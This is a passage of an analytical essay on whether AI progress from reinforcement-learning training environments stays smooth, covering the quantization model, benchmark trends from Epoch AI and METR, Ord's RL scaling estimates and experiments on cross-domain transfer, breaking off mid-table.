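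The smoothing is weaker when some environments contribute much more progress than others. Suppose 100 environments still arrive each year, but one large one, perhaps for general computer use, accounts on average for half of all progress, and 99 small ones share the rest. The variation is then about 50%, the same as with four equal arrivals. The smoothing depends on the number of arrivals that make up most of the progress, so a count of all the environments that companies buy can be very misleading.

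Arrivals may also depend on a shared bottleneck, such as the supply of chips or of engineers who can build reliable verifiers. A change in that supply can speed up or delay many domains at once. Take 100 domains with an average of one arrival each per year. If the yearly gains of any two domains have a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation of the total is 33% of its mean, instead of the 10% it would be if the domains were independent. Adding more domains cannot reduce it below about 32%.

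The arithmetic also assumes an average rate of arrivals. It can explain why progress stays close to a line, but not why the line has a particular slope or why that slope should last. If developers cut their spending by half, progress could continue just as smoothly at half the speed. Greenblatt's argument about the slope relies instead on growing effort and on companies' ability to switch to the next good idea.

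A smooth total also doesn't show how steadily a particular domain improves. In the example with 100 domains, about 37 get no new environment in an average year, and five get none for three years. A person can experience even more abrupt change, because an AI system becomes useful at a job only when it is reliable enough. One of Greenblatt's readers described such a step at his workplace, when a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became the first model to write routine code reliably. The improvements before and after seemed less important to him, because earlier models were not good enough to use and later ones were still not good enough for the critical parts of the program.

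### A precedent in pretraining

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes mathematically how small jumps could add up to a smooth curve in pretraining. A model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls smoothly as developers add data and enlarge the model, but particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. To explain both observations, the paper proposes that a model learns separate units of knowledge or skill, called quanta, and that it either has or hasn't learned each one.

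Some quanta help with prediction more often than others, and a model learns the most useful ones first. The proposal assumes that their frequencies follow a power law, so that the quantum in position k is useful with probability

p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

Here α is a positive constant. Once a model has learned the first n quanta, its avoidable loss comes from all the cases that need one of the others. Adding up their frequencies gives another power law:

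avoidable loss ∝ n^−α

Michaud and colleagues assume that a model needs some minimum number of examples, τ, to learn a quantum. A training set of D examples contains about D × p_k examples of quantum k, so learning stops at quantum n, where this number falls to τ. As a result, n grows in proportion to (D ÷ τ)^(1/(α+1)). If α is 0.4, halving the avoidable loss takes about 5.7 times as many quanta and 11 times as much data. Learning each quantum is a jump, but the later quanta are so numerous and so rarely useful that the total loss falls smoothly.

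The team tested the mechanism by training a small neural network on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether three particular positions in a string of 100 bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Extra bits identified the subtask. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law. On each subtask, the network made no progress for a while and then improved abruptly. Because these improvements came at different times, roughly from the most frequent subtask to the least, the average loss fell smoothly, following a power law.

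Real language models fit the theory less neatly. When the team compared models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens of text, some tokens became predictable at one particular size, but most improved across several sizes. The theory can explain this if most tokens depend on many quanta. Michaud and colleagues admit that gradual learning might be a simpler explanation, and they call the assumption that everything comes in discrete units probably their riskiest. To check whether skills follow a power law, they also grouped tokens by how training on each would change the model's weights. The group sizes fell with an exponent of −1.24, and the predicted value was −1.08. With an uncertainty of at least 0.2, the result is compatible with the theory but isn't a severe test of it.

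Later work has revised parts of the quantization model. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), it predicts the benefit of larger models well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training, and a model in which skills depend on one another comes closer to published results. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that average loss can hide breakthroughs on particular groups of examples. It also cautions that a sudden improvement on a task may come from several partial skills combining rather than from the model acquiring a single skill.

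The precedent applies only partly to bespoke data. In pretraining, the frequency of a skill in ordinary text determines when a model learns it. A company that buys training data changes that frequency. Suppose a model needs 1,000 examples of a skill that appears once in 10 million samples of text. It could get them from 10 billion samples of ordinary text, or the company could buy 1,000 custom-made examples. In the quantization model, bespoke data thus let a model learn a rare skill earlier than it would from ordinary text, which is an assumption of the domain-by-domain view. Whether total progress stays smooth then depends on the number, size and timing of these purchases.

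An experiment on AI agents shows the same contrast between single tasks and averages. For *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's Seed team gave five models at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, including scientific problems, programming, office work and games. The agents received feedback as they worked and could submit improved versions. Progress on single tasks was often irregular, with long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and some reversals. Each model's average score across all tasks followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of time, with an R² of at least 0.997 (a perfect fit is 1). Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the average scores for the remaining 5.5 hours to within about one point out of 100.

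The error of the fit shrank steadily as the team averaged over more tasks, as expected if the jumps are independent. The smallest group in *EdgeBench* has eight tasks, and if tasks are independent, its average should be about four times as noisy as the average of all 134. But the curves are smoother partly because they record the best score so far, which can't fall. The experiment also measured how agents improve during one long attempt, with no change to their weights. It shows the effect of averaging over varied tasks, but doesn't test whether successive purchases of training data would average out in the same way.

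### Data work before custom environments

If better data was already contributing substantially to AI progress before 2024, custom environments would continue the existing trend rather than add a new force with an unpredictable effect. One researcher argues from his experience of the field that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress, meaning whatever more computing power can't explain, is progress in data. His example is Qwen3, which performs far better than the older Llama 2 despite having almost the same architecture. He credits its training data, which developers had matched much more closely to the abilities that people test. He offered no measurements, but he suggested separating the effects of data and model design by training old and new designs on both old and new data.

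A small experiment published in 2026 did much the same, combining model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of text from the same years. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The oldest text collection was OpenWebText, made up of pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the newest was UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered. The experimenters trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. At 10^19 FLOP, replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data improved results as much as a 12.0-fold increase in computing would have, while replacing the recipe was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase.

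The two gains overlap. Multiplied together, they would come to 44, but the experiment found a joint improvement of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. The result supports the claim that data mattered a great deal, but not that data and recipes made separate contributions that can be multiplied.

The result also comes from small models, which have little capacity to spare and so benefit more from careful filtering than large models, which can absorb plenty of mediocre text. Some improvements in model design help only at large scale, often by making large training runs possible. The choice of benchmark matters too. The Pile, a varied collection that includes medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, and the experimenters suspect that such material does little for questions about ordinary English prose. A test of legal or medical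 work might have ranked the two differently. Most of the collections were selected from the same web archive, and the experiment included no RL and no data written by experts for training. It is good evidence that developers were improving their data before custom environments became important, but weaker evidence that buying environments will have similar returns.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a different breakdown of efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023. They attribute 88% of the gains they can reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. One was the move from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better division of computing power between larger models and more data. They estimate that better data selection improved efficiency by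 a factor of at most 3, but consider this too uncertain to include in the total.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Gundlach and colleagues measure how well a model predicts text, and data that improve its answers to questions may do little to improve that measure. But their experiments also suggest another source of smooth progress. A transformer needed about 8 times less computing power than an LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. One invention can therefore produce a gain that grows for years as developers increase their computing power. If this explains most of the steady trend, the trend depends less on a supply of many independent advances than Greenblatt supposes, and more on growth in computing power. If that growth then slowed, environments would have to supply some of the progress it had been producing.

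### How steady the measured trends are

Top scores on the ECI have risen in a fairly straight line since late 2024. Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year, against 6 for models without reasoning. It fitted the faster line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. All 13 are within about 2.2 points of the line, or roughly two months of progress. The method guarantees some of this regularity, because Epoch AI fitted the line to the same models and a series of records can't go down.

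Greenblatt's prediction has held up well on this index. The record rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, which came out a month before his essay, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. The two rates may differ more than these figures suggest, because the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which puts the second rate anywhere from 11 to 19 points a year. Still, there is no sign of the leap he argued against.

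The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 fits his view less well. The line for reasoning models starts almost 5 points above the older line, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate, and then rises more than twice as fast. That is a bigger change than "somewhat above trend" suggests, but its date and size depend on the method. Epoch AI earlier estimated that progress accelerated in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, using older data that it called highly uncertain.

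Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration on four measures, comparing types of curve by how well they predicted later results. Progress sped up on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. A jump combined with a steeper line best predicted results on these three, but other accelerating curves also did well, so the report doesn't settle on a precise rate. The fourth measure, based on machine-learning problems where a model gets five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. That may be because companies had not focused their RL on such conditions, though there was only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The three measures that showed acceleration draw heavily on programming and mathematics, so even a reliable overall trend may describe other work poorly.

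The pace of METR's time horizon depends on where the trend begins. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its tests from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the doubling times:

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

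METR did not retest the earliest models, so the 2019 figure for the new tasks still uses their old results. The choice of tasks also changes the results for individual models. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while an early version of GPT-4 had its time horizon fall by more than half.

These differences matter for any forecast based on the trend. Greenblatt wrote that, by simple extrapolation, in three years models would complete half of all month-long tasks that are self-contained and easy to check. A month of work is about 167 hours, or just over six doublings from GPT-5's original 138 minutes. At a steady rate of one doubling every 196 days, this would take 3.3 years, and at one every 89 days it would take 1.5.

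A reader of the essay objected that METR's trend was noisy, had kept its recent pace for only about two years and didn't measure what people care about most. He contrasted it with more established trends such as Moore's law and the energy efficiency of solar power. He agreed that a leap was unlikely, but thought a slowdown by 2027 was more likely than a speed-up. The objection is serious because an advance can already be part of a trend only if that trend is well established.

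More measurements have not made METR's trend much more precise. The new set has 31 tasks that METR expects to take people at least eight hours, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, the central estimate is 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. METR (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated in its February progress report, meaning the best models pass almost all of it. METR also measures some models late and skips others, which can move the apparent date of a jump. A short stall or leap in software ability could easily go unnoticed in this record.

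### Why longer tasks have not slowed progress

The steady trend is surprising in one respect, because in RL a model has to finish a task before the verifier can score the result, so longer tasks use more computing power per score. Suppose the computing power needed for each attempt is proportional to task length. If tasks became 3.6 times longer in a year while computing power for RL grew tenfold, which is Sourbut's rough estimate for recent growth, developers could run 2.8 times as many attempts. If tasks became 17 times longer and computing power grew only fourfold, they would have to cut the number of attempts by about three quarters.

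Sean Goedecke, in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, offers several reasons why a slowdown hasn't been obvious. One is that developers may be getting far more out of their equipment by fixing mistakes. He repeats a second-hand story that OpenAI first trained GPT-4 with a number format too coarse for adding up many small values, which could have ruined much of the work. He also thinks progress may have slowed without anyone being able to tell, because people can easily spot the errors of a system less capable than themselves but struggle to rank systems near their own level.

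Goedecke's remaining explanation is that models can become more useful without becoming more intelligent. A model may fail at a long task because it gives up. He cites a puzzle experiment in which models worked out that a solution would take hundreds of steps and didn't attempt it. Persistence and familiarity with common tools may need much less training than a general gain in reasoning, and they help with many long tasks. This could explain why time horizons grew quickly even though long tasks are expensive to practise. It would also make part of the growth a one-time gain, because a model that already persists to the end can't improve much more by persisting.

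Goedecke concludes that "lightning strikes" dominate AI development, meaning serious bugs, clever ideas, and abilities that improve dramatically in one area and not at all in another. This is close to the case of a few large arrivals, where progress varies a lot from year to year. It also conflicts with Greenblatt's limit on what a company can gain by fixing its mistakes. Goedecke describes bugs that make training a hundred times worse. If a fourfold gain equals half a year of progress, fixing one of those bugs would be worth about 20 months. Greenblatt's limit applies when a company knows that its largest run has failed and can fall back on a smaller one that works. An unnoticed bug may affect the smaller runs too, in which case the limit doesn't apply.

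## The case that broad enough training will carry over to untrained work

Greenblatt's argument could hold even if developers had to pay for every domain separately. Supporters of the broad-transfer view think developers won't have to, because they expect models trained in enough varied environments to improve at work nobody built tasks for. Their main reason is the precedent of pretraining, where models became broadly capable only after developers widened the training data.

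### The precedent in pretraining

Dario Amodei saw this at OpenAI when the company went from training GPT-1 on literary text to training GPT-2 on a wide sample of web pages. In his interview with Patel, he recalled that GPT-2 could do things nobody had trained it to do. Given a list of houses with their sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression on numbers it had never seen.

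Amodei draws on a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic inputs, including computing power, the amount and breadth of data, and an objective that keeps working at larger scales. Predicting text is one such objective, and reaching a goal in RL is another. He therefore sees no reason for RL to behave differently from text prediction once its tasks are as varied as GPT-2's training text.

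Barnett and colleagues use GPT-3 as their precedent. Before GPT-3, developers fine-tuned a pretrained model separately for each task. GPT-3 could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, and it often beat the specialised models. Barnett and colleagues think RL is still at the stage before GPT-3, because a model's new skills deteriorate quickly outside the situations it practised in. Their company, Mechanize, would gain if developers believed they needed thousands more environments.

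Neither precedent isolates the effect of variety. As Toby Ord notes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 also used about 100 times more computing power. A model of GPT-2's size trained on narrow data might have generalised better than GPT-1, and a small model trained on varied data might have generalised poorly.

If RL repeats the pattern, gains should stay close to the trained tasks at first. Later, models would get better at bookkeeping even if nobody had bought bookkeeping tasks to train them, and a developer who did buy some would need fewer than before. Gaps between domains would widen and then narrow. The first stage would look the same if progress had to be made domain by domain, so narrow gains today are consistent with both views.

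Amodei thinks the industry is partway through this process. Patel objected that if models really generalised, Amodei wouldn't need to distinguish between work that is easy to verify and work that isn't, since people become good at both. Amodei replied that transfer is a matter of degree. In the worst case he described, much of what models learn from verifiable work carries over, but models still can't do some of the work that is hard to verify.

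### How much variety is enough

If supporters can blame every failure on training that wasn't varied enough, no result could count against them. Barnett and colleagues do give numbers, though. They expect developers to need thousands of environments and roughly 10,000 years of tasks, measured by how long people would take to do each task once. DeepSeek used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP for R1's RL stage, on tasks that would take people about six years. Matching the computing power of a leading pretraining run would take about 1,000 times more, and so about 6,000 years of tasks, which they round up to 10,000. That is about 11 million eight-hour tasks, which they compare to the labour behind Windows Server 2008 or the video game GTA V.

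The calculation assumes that developers keep repeating each task as often as DeepSeek did. With ten times as many attempts per task, they would need only a tenth as many tasks. More importantly, they could reach the figure with 10,000 years of mathematics problems, which would add no variety. *some thoughts on the environment problem in agent training* makes a similar point about practice in repairing cloud systems, where ten million similar exercises would all teach the same lesson.

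A better definition would consider what the tasks reward. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared one LLM's solutions to 240 questions before and after RL on mathematics. In equally large samples, it used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before RL and 2.66 after. In their mathematical model of this effect, when an LLM trained with RL is given a new problem, it favours the strategies that succeeded on similar training problems.

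Suppose a model tries to solve a certain kind of problem by search 60% of the time, by algebra 30% and by trial and error 10%, and always carries out its chosen strategy correctly. If RL on similar problems rewards only algebra, the model ends up using algebra every time. Its success rate on a new task that requires algebra rises from 30% to 100%, but its success rate on one that requires trial and error falls from 10% to zero. On this account, training is varied enough for an untrained task if similar training tasks reward the strategies that task requires, and a thousand environments that reward the same strategy would provide little more variety than one.

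To test the claim, a developer would have to choose some domains in advance and exclude them from every stage of training. It could then increase the number of training domains while holding the total number of tasks and the computing power fixed. Otherwise, any improvement might come from extra practice rather than variety. If the broad-transfer view is right, scores in the excluded domains should rise as the number of training domains grows. Supporters would also have to say beforehand how many domains should be enough.

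### Scaling laws for RL

Developers deciding how much to spend on pretraining could consult public graphs showing how prediction improved over many orders of magnitude of computing power. Patel told Amodei that RL has no publicly known law of this kind. Amodei answered that RL results also rise in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of training time. He said other companies had published such results for mathematics contests and that Anthropic sees the same pattern across a wide variety of tasks, but he gave no figures.

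Some public work does exist. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to compare RL methods. They found that the pass rate R follows an S-shaped curve as computing power C increases:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of one training run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. Even so, they write that RL lacks predictive methods comparable to those for pretraining. The ceiling also depends on technical details. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61.

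This curve can't show whether more varied training helps. Khatri and colleagues held the model and the training data fixed, so more computing power meant more passes over the same mathematics problems. They tested the model on 1,000 problems set aside from the same collection. The formula has no term for the number of tasks or domains, the quantity that matters most to the broad-transfer view.

Cheng and colleagues tested such predictions on tasks further from the training data. They trained one model on mathematics alone and another on mathematics with some coding, fitted curves to the first 200 training steps, and continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the total computation. The curves predicted later results well in mathematics but less reliably in coding and planning. The average across all benchmarks was also easier to predict than individual benchmarks, so a smooth average could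 again hide erratic progress in one kind of work.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that RL produced smooth gains on tasks the model had not seen in training, and concludes that the gains generalise predictably. But it doesn't describe how different those tasks were from the training tasks, and new mathematics problems and work in a new profession would both count as unseen. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which fits power laws for agents that play the game Craftax, reports that there are still few studies of RL scaling laws.

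### Ord's estimate and Epoch AI's reply

Ord estimated how much RL a given gain requires from the slopes of graphs that OpenAI had published. OpenAI's o1 announcement included graphs of the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics contest, rising with the computing power used at run time and for RL. Using 100 times more at run time, which let the model reason for longer, raised the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. Using 100 times more for RL raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. A later graph for o3 gives about 15.5 points.

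Ord concludes that RL needs about twice as many tenfold increases as longer reasoning to produce the same gain. To extend the comparison to pretraining, he uses two earlier estimates that 1,000 times more computing at run time is worth about as much as 100 times more in training:

| Gain | Computing power for longer reasoning | Computing power for RL |
|---|---|---|
| From o1 to o3 | 3 times | 10 times |
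| From 20% to 80% on AIME | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| As large as one step between GPT generations | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

These are round numbers. Taken literally, the slopes for o1 and o3 imply that RL would need about 4,300 or 7,400 times more computing power, rather than 10,000, to go from 20% to 80%.

Early increases in RL were cheap because companies started with so little of it. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once a company spends as much on RL as on pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025, and Ord thought other companies were close. In a revised version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), he wrote that another 10 or 100 times more RL might bring one or two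 more jumps, after which he expected cheap scaling to end.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes how much these graphs can support, because they contain few data points and OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis. Ord's revised version partly answers the second complaint by including a copy of the o1 graph with relative numbers, which confirm the hundredfold range. The evidence still comes mostly from one company's models and one contest.

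Epoch AI's stronger objection is that RL has probably become more efficient since o3. It cites results from Khatri and colleagues in which the best method improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, though these experiments used far less computing power than OpenAI did. Epoch AI also expects that better and more varied environments have made RL more productive. That expectation supports the broad-transfer view, but Epoch AI gives no measurement of the effect of variety.

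Epoch AI's objection makes Ord's estimate much less certain, because a steeper slope would reduce the number of tenfold increases in RL compute needed for a given gain. If better methods doubled the slope, a gain as large as a GPT generation would need 1,000 times more RL compute instead of a million times more. For a company already using equal compute for RL and pretraining, this would still multiply total training compute by about 500, compared with about 50 for the same gain from pretraining.

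Epoch AI also argues that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability through long reasoning falls quickly. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems, one model needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, and another needed 5 million that December. At each model's price per token, the total cost fell to about a third in eight months. This makes existing abilities cheaper to use, but it doesn't give a model abilities in new domains.

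Ord's graphs all measure progress in domains that companies had trained for, so they show how much more training it takes to improve within a domain. If that takes a lot, developers may have a reason to train in more domains instead. Suppose each tenfold increase in RL in a domain adds 16.5 points there, and nothing transfers to other domains. A developer could increase RL in one domain from 1 unit to 100 and gain 33 points there. For the same total, it could increase RL in ten domains from 1 unit to 10 and gain 16.5 points in each. Buying varied environments would be worthwhile even without transfer, so it is weak evidence that developers expect transfer.

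Developers seem to be broadening their training. Epoch AI thinks much of the effort since o1 and o3 has gone into new domains. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, quotes Meta describing an update that used much more computing power for coding tasks and a wider range of environments. Since Meta changed both at once, it is unclear how much the wider range contributed.

### Whether RL teaches enough to produce breadth

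Ord's second argument bears more directly on transfer. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he compares how much a model can learn per token in pretraining and in RL. Late in pretraining, each token offers about 3 bits of new information. In RL with a pass-or-fail verifier, the model may produce 10,000 tokens before it receives a result worth at most one bit. For long agent tasks, he guesses it produces a million. A result carries a full bit when half of all attempts pass, but at a pass rate of 2% it carries about 0.14 bits on average.

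Ord suspects that this scarcity reduces breadth more than depth. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that developers had no particular interest in, from fashion advice to Ming dynasty politics, and users kept finding abilities that surprised the company releasing the model. RL's clearest successes have been in subjects that companies chose to train. Ord recalls that when DeepMind trained agents on Atari games, learning one game usually interfered with learning another.

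Ord presents this as a hypothesis and lists several weaknesses. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, verifiers can award partial credit, and one bit of information about whether a plan worked may be more useful than the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. The Atari agents also lacked the broad knowledge that a language model has before RL begins. If such a model can already use a good strategy and only needs to choose it more often, a few bits may be enough. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that much of RL's effect comes from changing how often a model chooses strategies it already has, although 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in 16 attempts by the original model.

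### Free text and purpose-built environments

Web text was free and already varied when developers collected it, but training environments have to be built. Barber and Denain cite a 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over a year. Besiroglu and colleagues think the most useful ones will take full-time specialists months to build. An environment that trains a model to do infrastructure engineering, for instance, would have to test whether a system keeps running when parts of it fail, stays secure and copes with growth.

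Barnett and colleagues had proposed a cheaper source of training tasks three weeks earlier, which they call replication training. A model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically. Scoring is fairly objective because the original program supplies the correct behaviour, and the internet holds a great deal of software to copy, though people would still have to write thorough tests. Replication training could bring the supply of RL tasks closer to the abundance of web text, but the tasks would all involve software. Barnett and colleagues doubt that it would make models competent managers or planners in other fields.

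Other developers use automated systems to produce simulated applications in bulk for training agents to use computers. Pandya, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe recent examples in *Echoverse*. They argue that the bottleneck has moved from the number of environments to their content, including how much realistic behaviour each one has and whether it targets interactions that agents get wrong. The contrast with free text is therefore weaker than when people built each environment by hand, but having many environments still doesn't guarantee that they cover a wide range of tasks.

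Much of what looked like transfer in GPT-3 may have been learned directly, because the web contains at least some text about almost every subject. Even a developer that never thought about bookkeeping trained its model on pages about it. RL, by contrast, covers only the domains for which someone built tasks, and developers tend to avoid work that is hard to verify. The model would therefore have to extend what it learned from tasks that are mostly easy to verify to work that often isn't.

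The analogy is most convincing for habits that many kinds of work share. Barnett and colleagues expect replication tasks to teach a model to follow long instructions exactly, notice its own mistakes and keep going after setbacks. A model that already knows bookkeeping from text could apply all three to a ledger it has never practised on. It is much less clear how practice elsewhere could teach the model facts nobody wrote down, such as which of a firm's suppliers routinely send incorrect invoices.

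## Whether training in one domain improves others

If practice on software teaches a model to notice its own mistakes and keep going after setbacks, the model should also do better at other work. Researchers can check this by training a model with RL in one domain and testing it in others before and after. The results range from large gains to serious losses. People also use the word "transfer" for several different things.

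### Knowledge, habits and reusable methods

If a model gets better at bookkeeping after practising tax tasks, it may have learned facts that both jobs require, such as how to write off the cost of a machine over several years. Such facts help only in domains that use them. Or the model may have learned working habits, such as checking totals, using a calculator and trying another approach after an error. These habits can help in distant domains, but they can't replace missing facts.

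People also say that RL generalises when a training method that worked in one domain works in another, once somebody has built tasks there. One reader of Greenblatt's essay argued that progress in verification wasn't limited to mathematics, because RL had also improved a model's fiction. Judges preferred its chapters to the original model's in about 65% of comparisons. Another reader pointed out that the experimenters had trained the model on fiction and hadn't tested whether it also improved at mathematics or software. A reusable method means less work for each new domain, but a developer still has to build tasks there and train the model on them, so this kind of generalisation doesn't support the broad-transfer view.

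### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion weights, on nothing but mathematics problems. One copy learned by RL, with a reward for each correct final answer. Another imitated correct solutions that a larger model had written. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

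| Test | Before training | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics contest) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

The RL copy improved on all eight tests outside mathematics, while the imitating copy got worse on six of them. The RL copy seems to have learned habits of reasoning more than knowledge, since its gains were large in programming, where careful reasoning helps, and small on medical questions, which depend more on facts. RL on mathematics also mainly changed how the model used words that organise an argument, such as "But" and "So", while imitation changed how it used many words that had little to do with the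 problem.

The jump in the planning score is harder to interpret. RL and imitation are very different methods, yet both raised the score from about 11% to between 65% and 69%. They may just have taught the model to answer in the format the test required, which models with only pretraining often fail to do.

Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 existing reasoning models and found that most of those that had become good at mathematics had not improved in other domains. The models trained with RL did consistently better than those trained by imitation. The controlled experiment is better evidence on this point because the existing models also differed in size, data and design.

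People who build training tasks are less impressed by mathematics. The founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities, and another interviewee thought that mathematics "might be shrinking" as a share of the work. These are opinions rather than measurements, and the founder's company may earn more from elaborate environments than from simple problems. Still, they are compatible with the experiment. Qwen3-14B-Base had yet to learn long reasoning, whereas a leading company's model has already been trained on it extensively, so more mathematics problems may do little to improve its other abilities.

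### Six domains compared

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, compared six domains under the same conditions: mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", which means working out a program's inputs or outputs without running it. They built Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems from these domains with automatic verifiers. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights on 3,000 problems from each domain separately, and on the combined 18,000.

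The model improved at mathematics, coding and science even when the training problems came from other domains. It made large gains in logic, simulation and table problems only when it trained on them directly. Training on other domains helped with easy mathematics and coding tests, but much less with hard ones such as AIME 2024, and hardly at all with the hardest logic and simulation tests.

The model trained on a mixture of all six domains did about as well in each domain as a specialised model, and sometimes better. The mixture contained as many problems from each domain as the specialised training did, so the domains did not seem to interfere with one another. However, for every run the team reported the version of the model with the best average across the tests. This probably makes transfer look somewhat better than it would be on work a developer couldn't test in advance.

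The team then trained two models on the full collection and compared them with models that other groups had trained from the same starting point, mostly on mathematics or science. The difference was enormous on Zebra Puzzles, in which the solver has to deduce who lives where from a list of clues. Guru-7B, which had practised such puzzles, scored 39%, and its three rivals scored 1% or less. IFEval and LiveBench, a mixed examination, fell outside the six domains and showed a different pattern:

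| Test outside the six domains | Guru-7B | Best rival of that size | Guru-32B | Best rival of that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 35.8 | 39.6 | 55.5 | 55.3 |
| LiveBench | 18.6 | 19.8 | 34.3 | 28.8 |

Broader training gave the smaller model no advantage on unfamiliar tests and gave the larger model an advantage on one of two. These results so far give little support to the broad-transfer view, though six domains may be too few for the effect it predicts to appear.

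Training on harder problems in one domain can also reduce performance in another. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues replaced mixed mathematics problems with mostly difficult ones, the 7B model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval, an easy programming test, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

### How pretraining can make transfer look larger

The Guru team suspects that mathematics, coding and science benefit so readily from training in other domains because the pretraining data contained so much of all three. RL in almost any domain could then bring out abilities the model already has. The team did not vary the pretraining, so this remains a hypothesis, but a simple calculation shows how strong the effect could be.

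Suppose a model can solve 60% of mathematics problems but presents its answers properly only half the time, so it scores 30%. It can solve 6% of logic puzzles and scores 3% for the same reason. Coding practice then teaches it to present every answer properly, which raises its mathematics score by 30 points and its logic score by 3. Both gains come from the same habit, and the model has learned no mathematics, but an experimenter who tested only mathematics would conclude that coding practice transfers extremely well.

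There is some evidence that RL can draw out abilities a model already has. Cheng, Hao and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were wrong or random. A random reward can't teach mathematics, so the ability must already have been there. In their own tests on AIME problems, the original 7B model caught up with the RL-trained one when each was allowed 64 attempts per problem. For that model, RL had made correct solutions more frequent without extending the range of problems it could solve. RL did extend the range on Zebra Puzzles, which are probably rarer in pretraining data.

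Training that brings out knowledge a model already has is useful, and customers won't care where the improvement came from. But the gains can't continue indefinitely, and they are smallest in domains that pretraining covered badly. This is also where progress should stall if the domain-by-domain view is right.

### Training agents in a single environment

An agent has to choose a series of actions and react to the results, so habits might matter more for agents than for models that answer one question at a time. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained agents in one environment and tested them in five. The agents shopped online (WebShop), answered questions with a search engine (SearchQA), crafted objects as in Minecraft (TextCraft), did household chores described in text (ALFWorld) or moved around a grid (BabyAI). The base models were versions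 of Qwen2.5 that could already follow instructions. For the version with 7 billion weights, the success rates changed by these numbers of points:

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
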